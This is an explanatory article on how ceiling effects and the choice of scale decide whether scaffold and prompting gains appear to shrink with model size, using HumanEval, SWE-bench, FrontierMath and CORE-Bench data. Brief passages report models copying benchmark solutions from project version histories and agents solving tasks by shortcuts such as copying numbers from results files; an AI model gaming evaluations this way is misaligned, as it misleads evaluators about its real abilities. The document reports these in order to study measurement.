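# Ceiling effects and the choice of scale in judging whether enhancement gains shrink with model size

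## Enhancements, model size and what it means for a gain to shrink

A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a finished AI model without another large training run. Some enhancements change only the user's prompt. Others connect the model to a calculator or web browser, or run it inside a program that keeps it working on a task over many steps. Enhancements raise scores on many of the tests researchers use to compare models, and a recurring claim is that they help large models less than small ones. The same test results can support or contradict this claim, depending on the unit used to measure improvement.

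### Training compute and benchmarks

The models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that produce text and have many adjustable numbers called parameters. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text and adjusts the parameters until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but common estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a computing cost of around $50 million. Developers pay this much because performance rises fairly predictably with training compute.

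A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. HumanEval, for instance, consists of short programming problems, and automated tests check each solution. GAIA has 466 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right, so it cannot exceed 100%.

### A prompt, a tool and a scaffold

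Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five kinds: prompting methods, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training after the main one).

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known prompting method. The user includes a few solved examples with their reasoning in the prompt, and the model then writes its own intermediate steps before answering. This needs no training, but the longer answers can cost up to ten times as much to generate.

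Toolformer, a tool enhancement, fine-tuned a language model with 6.7 billion parameters to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other programs, using roughly 0.1% of the original training compute. The fine-tuned model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, arithmetic and questions about dates.

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, built a simple one. The program sends the model a description of its situation, runs the reply as a command on a computer, appends the output to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the task ends. METR then built more elaborate versions. The most complex one generated eight possible actions at every step and used a second model, which METR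 had trained on human ratings, to pick the best.

In this field, "cheap" refers to the cost of training, and running an enhanced model can still be very expensive. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos set the limits at a one-time cost of 10% of the original training cost and a hundredfold increase in running cost, and described both numbers as very arbitrary.

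### Four scores and two gains

Testing whether an enhancement helps a larger model less requires scoring a smaller and a larger model, each with and without the enhancement. A model's gain is its score with the enhancement minus its score without it. The claim that gains shrink with model size means that the larger model's gain is smaller.

Lifland and colleagues collected four such scores on HumanEval, using a scaffold called LATS (Language Agent Tree Search). LATS has the model write several solutions, tests them, has the model comment on what failed, and continues searching from the most promising attempts. It multiplies the running cost by about 168, which exceeds the limit they set. GPT-3.5, the smaller model, solved 48.1% of the problems on its own and 86.9% with LATS, a gain of 38.8 points. GPT-4 solved 79% on its own and 94.4% with LATS, a gain of 15.4 points, which is 23.4 points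 less than GPT-3.5's.

One can run the same subtraction the other way. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 30.9 points without the scaffold and by 7.5 with it, so its lead narrowed by the same 23.4 points. Any data in percentage points that show scaffolds mattering less for better models therefore also show better models mattering less once one has a scaffold. People tend to find the first description more natural, but the two are equivalent in points.

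The 79% for GPT-4 is an average of four published results that range from 67% to 87%. GPT-4's gain is 27.4 points with the lowest result and 7.4 with the highest. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. METR's success rates on its own tasks had margins of error of about six points either way. If four independent scores each have that margin, the difference between two gains has a margin of about twelve points. Running every model on the same tasks narrows the margin somewhat, but even fairly precise scores can leave much uncertainty about whether the gain shrank.

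A bare language model can't do a task that requires browsing the web, so researchers usually compare an elaborate scaffold with a plain one and treat the plain one's score as the score "without" the enhancement. They may also have tuned the elaborate scaffold on a single model. METR, for example, did most of its work on GPT-4 and then applied the techniques to GPT-3.5, and it warned that GPT-3.5 might have done better with equal attention.

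It is also not obvious in advance whether larger or smaller models should gain more from enhancements. Davidson and colleagues observed in 2023 that larger models often gain more. Chain-of-thought prompting helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use their tools. But Lifland and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4 gains less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does.

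### Three things "shrink" can mean

The claim that an enhancement does less for a larger model may mean that it adds fewer percentage points, removes a smaller share of the model's errors (the error cut), or matches a smaller proportional increase in training compute. The compute-equivalent gain measures the last of these. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. In the invented example below, the large model took ten times as much compute to train as the small one.

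| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (small model = 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Score without the enhancement | 40% | 70% |
| Score with the enhancement | 70% | 85% |
| Points gained | 30 | 15 |
| Errors before and after | 60% → 30% | 30% → 15% |
| Share of errors removed | half | half |
| Compute at which an unenhanced model reaches the enhanced score | 10 | 300 |
| Training compute replaced | 10-fold | 30-fold |

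In percentage points, the larger model gains half as much from the enhancement as the smaller one. The enhancement halves the errors of both models, so the gain is the same in relative error reduction. Measured by the training compute needed to match it, the gain is three times as large for the larger model, because going from 70% to 85% by training alone takes so much compute.

The gain in points and the share of errors removed can be calculated from the four scores alone. Expressing the gain as an equivalent increase in compute also requires knowing how unenhanced models score at other levels of compute. Suppose an unenhanced model reached 85% at 50 units of compute instead of 300. The enhancement would then be equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute for the large model and a tenfold increase for the small one, so the gain would shrink with model size instead of growing, even though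 the four scores were unchanged.

When the larger model starts from the higher score, it has fewer errors to remove, so an enhancement that removes a smaller share of them must also add fewer points. But an enhancement that adds fewer points to the larger model may still remove the same share of its errors, or a larger one. A smaller gain in points is therefore the weaker finding, and it is the one people usually report.

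The HumanEval scores come close to the invented pattern. LATS removed about 75% of GPT-3.5's errors and 73% of GPT-4's, while the gain in points fell by more than half. But the two shares are this similar only if GPT-4's baseline is taken to be the 79% average. With the other published baselines, the share of GPT-4's errors removed ranges from 57% to 83%.

### What goes on the horizontal axis

"Larger" is ambiguous too. It may refer to the number of parameters, to training compute, or loosely to how capable a model is.

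Training compute grows in proportion to parameter count only if the developer trains every model on the same amount of text, as OpenAI did with the GPT-3 family. DeepMind trained the 9-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, its family of programming models, on more text than the 300-million-parameter version. As a result, by the figures that Davidson and colleagues use, the larger model has about 31 times as many parameters but took about 100 times as much compute to train.

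Capability can change while the other two stay the same. METR ran GPT-4 before fine-tuning in its simple scaffold and got a success rate of 5%. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions and use tools, scored 30%. Most of the difference probably comes from the fine-tuning, though some may arise because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the earlier model. One can describe this as an enhancement that added about 25 percentage points to one model's success rate, or as a move from a weaker model to a stronger one. The choice matters because a developer who trains a skill into a model leaves less for an outside scaffold to add.

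*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) applies this idea to machine-learning engineering tasks and hypothesizes that the benefit of a harness depends more on how much training as a coding agent a model has received than on the model's size. In its experiments, weaker models still gained from a hand-designed search procedure, while more capable ones did as well or better in a plain loop. If the hypothesis is right, a gain that seems to shrink with model size is shrinking with coding-agent training, which developers happened to increase at the same time.

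Researchers who train their own models can separate these factors. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained networks of twelve sizes, from 0.10 million to 11.5 million parameters, to imitate a small model working inside a scaffold. The imitators' shortfall against the scaffolded original shrank as they grew, and eventually vanished. The networks can be compared cleanly by parameter count, but even the largest is some 15,000 times smaller than GPT-3. The experiment also addresses a slightly different question, because only the imitators grow while the scaffolded original stays fixed.

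Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model knows its size or training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, names missing compute figures as a main reason why estimates of AI progress are so uncertain. Researchers therefore use release order, price or product tier instead. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ranked Anthropic's models by tier, from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. He predicted before collecting any data that the strongest models would show the smallest differences between scaffolds, but on the harder tasks Opus showed the largest difference of the three. These substitutes are reasonable for models that one company sells at the same time, because the more expensive model is usually larger. Across companies or years, they also reflect differences in data and fine-tuning. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for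 a year without much growth in training compute, so a chart by release date could show enhancement gains shrinking while compute barely changed.

Some studies only label one model weak and the other strong. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. GPT-5.4-mini gained on every benchmark, and Gemini-3.5-flash gained on essentially one. If "weak" means "scored low on this benchmark without the scaffold", the same baseline score is used to rank the model and to calculate its gain. A model with an unlucky baseline run will then look weak and also seem to gain a lot, so gains will appear to shrink somewhat with strength even if they don't. Ranking the models on a separate set of tasks avoids this.

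### Who needs to know

Forecasters of AI progress often account for better techniques by using effective compute, the actual training compute multiplied by the factor by which those techniques reduce the compute needed. An enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute today enters as a factor of five. Epoch AI explains that the simple version of this calculation assumes the same factor at every scale, so a forecast for models a hundred times larger goes wrong if the factor changes. These forecasters need gains expressed as equivalent compute, which a table of percentage-point gains does not provide.

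Lifland and colleagues had a related worry about models whose weights (the trained parameters) are published or stolen. Nobody can take such a model back, and it keeps improving for as long as people invent enhancements for it. To estimate the risk, they drew a grid of successive models against successive generations of enhancements, which repeats the four-score comparison many times. They concluded that the published data were not enough to fill in the grid and that someone would have to run the experiments.

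Before a model's release, safety evaluators need to know whether it could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. A test with today's scaffolds gives only a lower bound on what the model may do with next year's. Evaluators can partly address this by testing with good enhancements from the start. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must use at least state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities, such as scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. Evaluators can cover the rest with a safety margin, setting the alarm below the dangerous level to leave room for later enhancements. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold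 of concern once it passed half of the tasks.

The margin needed depends on how much later enhancements will add, which METR's experiments were an early attempt to measure. After OpenAI's own fine-tuning had brought GPT-4 to 30%, METR's better prompts, extra tools and action-picking model raised it to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get from a competently fine-tuned model, but still expected substantial headroom to remain. To apply the 8-point gain to a newer model, an evaluator would have to decide what stays constant, such as the number of points gained or the share of errors removed. The gain removed about 11% of GPT-4's errors, but the same 8 points would remove 40% of the errors of a model that already scores 80%.

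## How a benchmark's ceiling hides part of a gain

LATS raised GPT-3.5's HumanEval score by 38.8 points and GPT-4's by 15.4, but GPT-4 could have gained at most 21. So at least 17.8 points of the 23.4-point difference were unavoidable, however well LATS worked with GPT-4.

This is a ceiling effect, but "ceiling" has other meanings too. It can mean the top of the scale, at 100%. It can also mean a limit below 100%, where faulty tasks reject even correct answers. And it can mean a pile-up, where several systems answer nearly everything correctly and their scores bunch together. Differences between strong models shrink near the top of the scale, but a long enough test can still detect them. If two systems answer every task correctly, the data show no difference between them.

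### The top of the scale

A benchmark's ceiling starts to shrink measured gains while scores are still well below 100%. Suppose the difficulties of a benchmark's tasks follow a bell curve, and a model solves every task easier than its own ability. Ability is measured in standard deviations above or below the mean task difficulty, so a model with ability 0 solves half the tasks. Now suppose an enhancement raises every model's ability by half a standard deviation.

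| Ability without the enhancement | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without it | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Score with it | 6.7% | 30.9% | 69.1% | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| Points gained | 4.4 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 1.7 |

The enhancement raises the ability of all five models by the same amount, but a researcher who tested only the three strongest would still see the gain shrink from 19.1 points to 1.7. The gain in points is the share of tasks whose difficulty lies between the model's ability before and after the enhancement. It shrinks for the strongest models because the benchmark has few very hard tasks.

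The ceiling doesn't change the order of the scores, and the gain can still be detected with more tasks. For the gain to be twice its sampling error, the middle model needs about 50 tasks and the strongest needs more than 400, assuming the runs with and without the enhancement are independent.

### The floor

The left half of the table shows the opposite pattern. Someone who tested only the three weakest models would find that the gain grows with ability, from 4.4 points to 19.1.

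Real benchmarks have floors like this. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and those in its top level, Tier 4, are research-level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a score of 2%, plus or minus two points, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, which is one problem out of 48. Connection errors affected eight of the 48 attempts, and Epoch generally had to count those as wrong, so the floor was partly technical. An enhancement that greatly improved such a model's undergraduate mathematics might not have raised this score at all.

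Guessing raises the floor of a multiple-choice test. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, which leaves 75 points for measuring what models know. On such a test, every gain in the table would shrink by a quarter, so the weakest model's 4.4 points would become 3.3. Guessing also adds noise. On 100 questions, a score near 2% typically varies by about 1.5 points from one sample of questions to another, while a score near 27% varies by about 4.4, which is more than the weakest model's 3.3-point gain.

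A floor can make an enhancement look as though it favours large models. This may explain part of the older evidence that larger models gain more, such as the chain-of-thought prompting results that Davidson and colleagues cite. Another possible explanation is that small models write bad reasoning steps. If a small model scores close to zero, or close to the guessing level, both with and without the enhancement, we can't use its scores to decide between these explanations.

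### When systems answer everything correctly

One way to deal with a squeezed scale is to replace it with a better one. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability from which questions they got right and how hard those questions were. Its ability scale has no top or bottom. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) studies an alternative that Choi had proposed earlier, on which ability runs from 0 (can do none of the tasks in a domain) to 1 (can do all of them). He reasoned that if a bounded scale measures better anywhere, it should be among strong test-takers on a test that is too easy for them.

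He simulated test-takers whose true abilities he knew, kept the questions fixed, and made the population stronger in steps until 24.7% had perfect scores. He then checked how well each scale ranked the top fifth. In the weakest population, where 0.2% had perfect scores, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability (1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation) was 0.545 on the unbounded scale and 0.537 on the bounded one. In the strongest population, it was 0.276 on the unbounded scale and 0.281 on the bounded one. The number of different ability estimates within the top fifth fell from almost 370 to about 43, by practically the same amount on both scales.

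Choi says he had hoped to find an advantage for his scale. He generated the answers with a standard item-response model, which he says favours the unbounded scale, but this matters little for the test-takers with perfect scores. They all gave the same answers, so no method can rank them from the data, whichever scale it uses.

The analyst still has to choose what value a perfect score gets on a scale. Choi's reanalysis of answers to the LSAT, the American law school admission test, put test-takers with perfect scores at 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the estimation method.

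A model with a perfect score both with and without a scaffold shows a gain of zero, however much the scaffold helps it on harder tasks. For a model that rises from 90% to 100%, the 10-point gain is only a lower bound on the enhancement's effect. If the same enhancement takes a smaller model from 60% to 90%, these scores aren't enough to determine which model's ability improved more. Determining that would require harder tasks.

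### Faulty tasks and the limit below 100%

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code to resolve it. Automated tests that the model can't see then check the result. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best published score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible.

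OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests require details the description never mentions. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

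o3 consistently solved 362 of the 500 problems, so those don't lower the benchmark's ceiling. If nobody can fairly solve 59.4% of the other 138, which is 82 problems or 16.4% of the full set, the true ceiling is 83.6%. A model that scored 80.9% would then be 2.7 points below the ceiling instead of 19.1.

The ceiling matters a good deal for the error cut. If an enhancement lifts a small model from 40% to 60% and a large one from 70% to 80%, both lose a third of their errors when the ceiling is 100%. If faulty tasks lower the ceiling, errors on those tasks should not count, because no enhancement could remove them.

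| Assumed ceiling | Error cut, small model (40% → 60%) | Error cut, large model (70% → 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 95% | 36% | 40% |
| 90% | 40% | 50% |
| 83.6% | 46% | 74% |

The two middle rows match the 5–10% benchmark error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as an earlier estimate (Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed"). Faulty tasks make up a larger share of a strong model's remaining errors than of a weak model's, so ignoring them understates an enhancement's effect on the strong model. The same correction applies to log-odds.

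A model can still exceed 83.6% if it remembers relevant details from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. This kind of memory also raises the score without an enhancement, and a scaffold can add nothing on a problem whose solution the model remembers. If newer models have seen more of the benchmark, their gains will look smaller for a reason unrelated to size.

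OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. The Decoder reports that roughly 30% of its tasks were broken, which would put the ceiling near 70%. Yet according to OpenAI, the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks had already climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some models had apparently copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Actual scores can therefore exceed the ceiling that an audit estimates for fair ones.

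FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose to 42% after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In Tiers 1–3, the easier part, 128 of 300 problems had errors. If each of these had been impossible to get right, the old ceiling there would have been about 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% before the corrections, which is much closer to 57% than to 100%.

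According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the correction raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version with 87% on Tiers 1–3. Its gap from GPT-5.4 Pro comes partly from the repairs and partly from the model, so the two scores aren't comparable. Higher scores with a similar ranking are roughly what one would expect if the faulty problems had squeezed the scores together without much changing the models' order.

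Faulty problems also don't affect all models equally, because a wrong answer key lowers the scores only of models that can solve the problem. When Epoch corrected the grading of one Tier 4 problem in January 2026, five configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained credit for answers that were already correct. Test settings can have a similar effect. In November 2025, Epoch allowed models to process ten times as much text per FrontierMath problem, because they were reaching the previous limit increasingly often.

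### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that ceiling, for example all at 30%, the benchmark is stagnant, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

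To measure this they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. They divide the difference by its standard error and turn the result R into an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of tasks. An ordinary standard error would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, including 14 that scored at least 0.9.

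The figure of nearly half depends on that square root. Take a benchmark with 400 tasks on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 91%. The index is 0.78, which is high. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be 0.007, which falls in the lowest of the five categories. When Akhtar and colleagues made this substitution, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more reliable than the count. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish a saturated benchmark from a stagnant one.

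Age and the number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, but some of that relationship is built in because the saturation formula includes the number of tasks.

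Several popular safeguards against saturation made no visible difference. Benchmarks with private test questions were as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to say much. Open-ended benchmarks resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones, with about 30 of each. Benchmarks with questions generated from templates did about as well as those with individually written questions. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

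Having experts write the questions seemed to delay saturation, because expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name BIG-Bench Hard and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as examples that had held up. ARC-AGI may have saturated since then. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the first version of ARC-AGI among the benchmarks on which top systems now cluster near the ceiling.

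Akhtar and colleagues name HumanEval, the source of the LATS scores, as a typical case of rapid saturation. A benchmark that can't distinguish between the best models is even less suited to comparing their gains, because gains are noisier than single scores.

### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

Nadgir and colleagues object to retiring a benchmark once its top scores bunch together. Their example is CORE-Bench Hard, which gives an AI agent (a model running inside a scaffold) a scientific paper's code, data and README file and asks it to reproduce the results.

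A review of the strongest agents' logs found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as copying a number from a results file already in the folder. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems. After repairs, removals and additions, the benchmark had 39 tasks and was still saturated. The best of 20 agents solved all 39, and several others solved 38. The 95% confidence interval for the perfect score reaches down to 91%, so that score can't be told apart from those just below it.

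The choice of scaffold still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in another scaffold, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them in CORE-Agent and 82.1% in a third scaffold, OpenCode. A benchmark that can't rank the best combinations of model and scaffold can still show what a scaffold adds, as long as the other combinations in the comparison score well below the top.

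Two equal scores can also hide different results on individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, failing seven tasks in each, but it failed only one task in both. Choosing the best scaffold for each task with hindsight would have raised its score to 100%. Task-level results stop revealing such differences only when there are no failures left, as with Choi's test-takers who had perfect scores.

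Other measurements, such as cost, can still improve when accuracy is near 100%. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both solved 97.4% of the tasks in Codex CLI, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. An enhancement that cut the cost by that much without changing accuracy would not show up in a table of scores. Nadgir and colleagues also ran five agents five more times each and asked them after every task how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, so it had much more room to improve than their accuracy did.

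In one study, five people reproduced results from 20 papers, with and without an agent's help, and the agent cut the time by about half. The true effect is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person had finished, so the recorded time was shorter than the work would have taken.

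## Percentage points, error rates and log-odds

Besides percentage points, researchers commonly express a gain in four ways, and each treats the ends of the scale differently. All four require only p₀, the score without the enhancement, and p₁, the score with it, both as fractions between 0 and 1.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the running example here, describes a scaffold in which a model writes a program, runs it against tests it also wrote, describes what went wrong in words, and tries again with those notes in its prompt. In the figures Lifland and colleagues collected, the scaffold raised GPT-3.5's HumanEval score from 48.1% to 68.1%.

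| Scale | Formula | GPT-3.5 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Points | p₁ − p₀ | 20.0 |
| Ratio of scores | p₁ / p₀ | 1.42 |
| Error cut | (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) | 39% |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 2.30 |
| Gain in log-odds | ln(odds ratio) | 0.83 |

The odds are the number of successes per failure. GPT-3.5 had 0.93 successes per failure on its own and 2.13 with Reflexion, an odds ratio of 2.30. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 at a score of 50%, 2.94 at 95% and −2.94 at 5%, and they have no upper or lower limit. Successive gains in log-odds add up: going from plain GPT-3.5 to Reflexion adds 0.83, and going from Reflexion to the stronger scaffold LATS adds another 1.13, for a total of 1.97 (the rounded parts sum to 1.96). The odds ratio and the difference in log-odds always rank gains in the same order, so only the log-odds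 appear below.

The odds ratio is also the ratio of scores multiplied by the factor by which errors fall:

odds ratio = (p₁ / p₀) × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

Near the bottom of the scale, the error rate barely changes in relative terms, so the odds ratio is close to the ratio of scores. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the score and gives an odds ratio of 2.02. Near the top, the odds ratio is instead close to the factor by which the error rate falls, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, also gives an odds ratio of 2.02.

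### A constant gain in log-odds

Suppose an enhancement adds the same amount b to every model's log-odds. The slope of the log-odds at a score p is 1 / (p(1 − p)), so a small gain b raises the score by about b·p(1 − p). The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The table uses b = 0.5.

| Score without the enhancement | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
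|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with it | 8.0% | 29.2% | 62.2% | 86.8% | 96.9% |
| Points gained | 3.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Estimate from b·p(1 − p) | 2.4 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Ratio of scores | 1.60 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Error cut | 3% | 11% | 24% | 34% | 38% |

The estimate is a little too high above 50%, because the slope in points falls as the score rises, and a little too low near the floor, because the slope there increases with the score.

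All five models gained equally in log-odds. But from the weakest model to the strongest, the gain in percentage points rises and then falls, the ratio of scores falls throughout, and the proportional cut in errors rises throughout. An enhancement with a constant effect in log-odds will therefore always seem to help stronger models more if we measure the proportional cut in errors, and less if we measure the ratio of scores.

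### Reflexion and LATS on HumanEval

In the 2023 figures from Lifland and colleagues, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from an average baseline of 79% to 91.0%. The table lists both models' gains from Reflexion and from LATS. LATS raised GPT-3.5 to 86.9% and GPT-4 to 94.4%.

| | Reflexion, GPT-3.5 | Reflexion, GPT-4 | LATS, GPT-3.5 | LATS, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 20.0 | 12.0 | 38.8 | 15.4 |
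| Ratio of scores | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Error cut | 39% | 57% | 75% | 73% |
| Log-odds | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.50 |

Reflexion improved GPT-4's score by fewer percentage points than the smaller model's, but it removed a larger share of GPT-4's errors and raised its log-odds of success by more. LATS gave GPT-4 a smaller gain in both percentage points and log-odds, while the share of errors removed was almost the same for the two models. Whether Reflexion's benefit shrank with model size therefore depends on the scale, and on the log-odds scale the benefit grew for Reflexion but shrank for LATS.

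LATS divided GPT-3.5's errors by 3.96 and GPT-4's by 3.75, nearly the same factor, but GPT-3.5's gain in log-odds was 0.47 larger. Of that gap, 0.41 arises because LATS multiplied GPT-3.5's score by 1.81 and GPT-4's by only 1.19. GPT-4 started at 79%, so no enhancement could have multiplied its score by more than 1.27. When two models with different baselines have their errors cut by the same factor, the weaker one always shows the larger gain in log-odds.

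When both baselines are below 50%, log-odds can instead make the stronger model's gain look smaller than it does in percentage points. Shinn and colleagues also ran Reflexion on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They added it to ReAct, a method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions such as searches. GPT-3.5 went from 26% to 38% and GPT-4 from 39% to 51%, a gain of 12 points each. GPT-4 had the larger cut in errors (20% against 16%) but the smaller gain in log-odds (0.49 against 0.56). With only 100 questions, these differences between the models are well within the noise.

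### The choice of baseline

The four results behind GPT-4's 79% average are 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. The table recalculates its gains from each of them.

| Baseline | Reflexion, error cut | Reflexion, log-odds | LATS, error cut | LATS, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at 67% | 73% | 1.61 | 83% | 2.12 |
| GPT-4 at 80% | 55% | 0.93 | 72% | 1.44 |
| GPT-4 at 82% | 50% | 0.80 | 69% | 1.31 |
| GPT-4 at 87% | 31% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.92 |
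| GPT-3.5 at 48.1% | 39% | 0.83 | 75% | 1.97 |

In log-odds, Reflexion helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5 if GPT-4's baseline was below about 81.4%, as two of the four published baselines are. For LATS, the break-even point is about 70%, and only the lowest baseline is below it. Using that baseline also reverses the comparison in percentage points for Reflexion, with GPT-4 gaining 24 points and GPT-3.5 gaining 20.

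The original papers help to explain the spread. The 67% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which also gives the 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the 67% on the base GPT-4 model, before fine-tuning it into an assistant, so a gain from 67% to 91% probably includes the effect of that fine-tuning as well as Reflexion's.

The highest figure is 86.6%, from *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In the same paper, GPT-4 gets about 75% on the same problems in a check of whether one answer per problem is enough to estimate its score. Lifland and colleagues list a result in which GPT-4 solved 84.1% of HumanEval when a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts worked, which is oddly lower than the 86.6% for a single attempt. Differences in prompts or model versions between papers must change scores by several points, which is as much as some of the gains.

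The safest baseline for a scaffold comes from the paper that tested it. On HumanEval, Shinn and colleagues report 80.1% for GPT-4 alone and 91.0% with Reflexion, but no score for GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 score of 68.1% comes from Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, which introduced LATS. The final version of that paper, from 2024, lowers the LATS scores from 86.9% to 83.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 94.4% to 92.7% for GPT-4. Lifland and colleagues used the first version's scores.

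Its baselines are 46.9% for GPT-3.5 and 80.1% for GPT-4. Against these, LATS adds 36.9 points to GPT-3.5 and 12.6 to GPT-4, removes 69% and 63% of their errors, and raises their log-odds by 1.77 and 1.15. The gain from LATS is now smaller for GPT-4 on every scale, and the shares of errors removed are no longer nearly equal. Reflexion still removes a larger share of errors for GPT-4 (55%) than for GPT-3.5 (40%), but its gains in log-odds are nearly equal, at 0.92 and 0.88.

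Even these comparisons aren't perfectly matched. GPT-3.5's baseline uses chain-of-thought prompting and GPT-4's doesn't. Some baselines also cover only 161 of the 164 problems, though Zhou and colleagues found that this made little difference.

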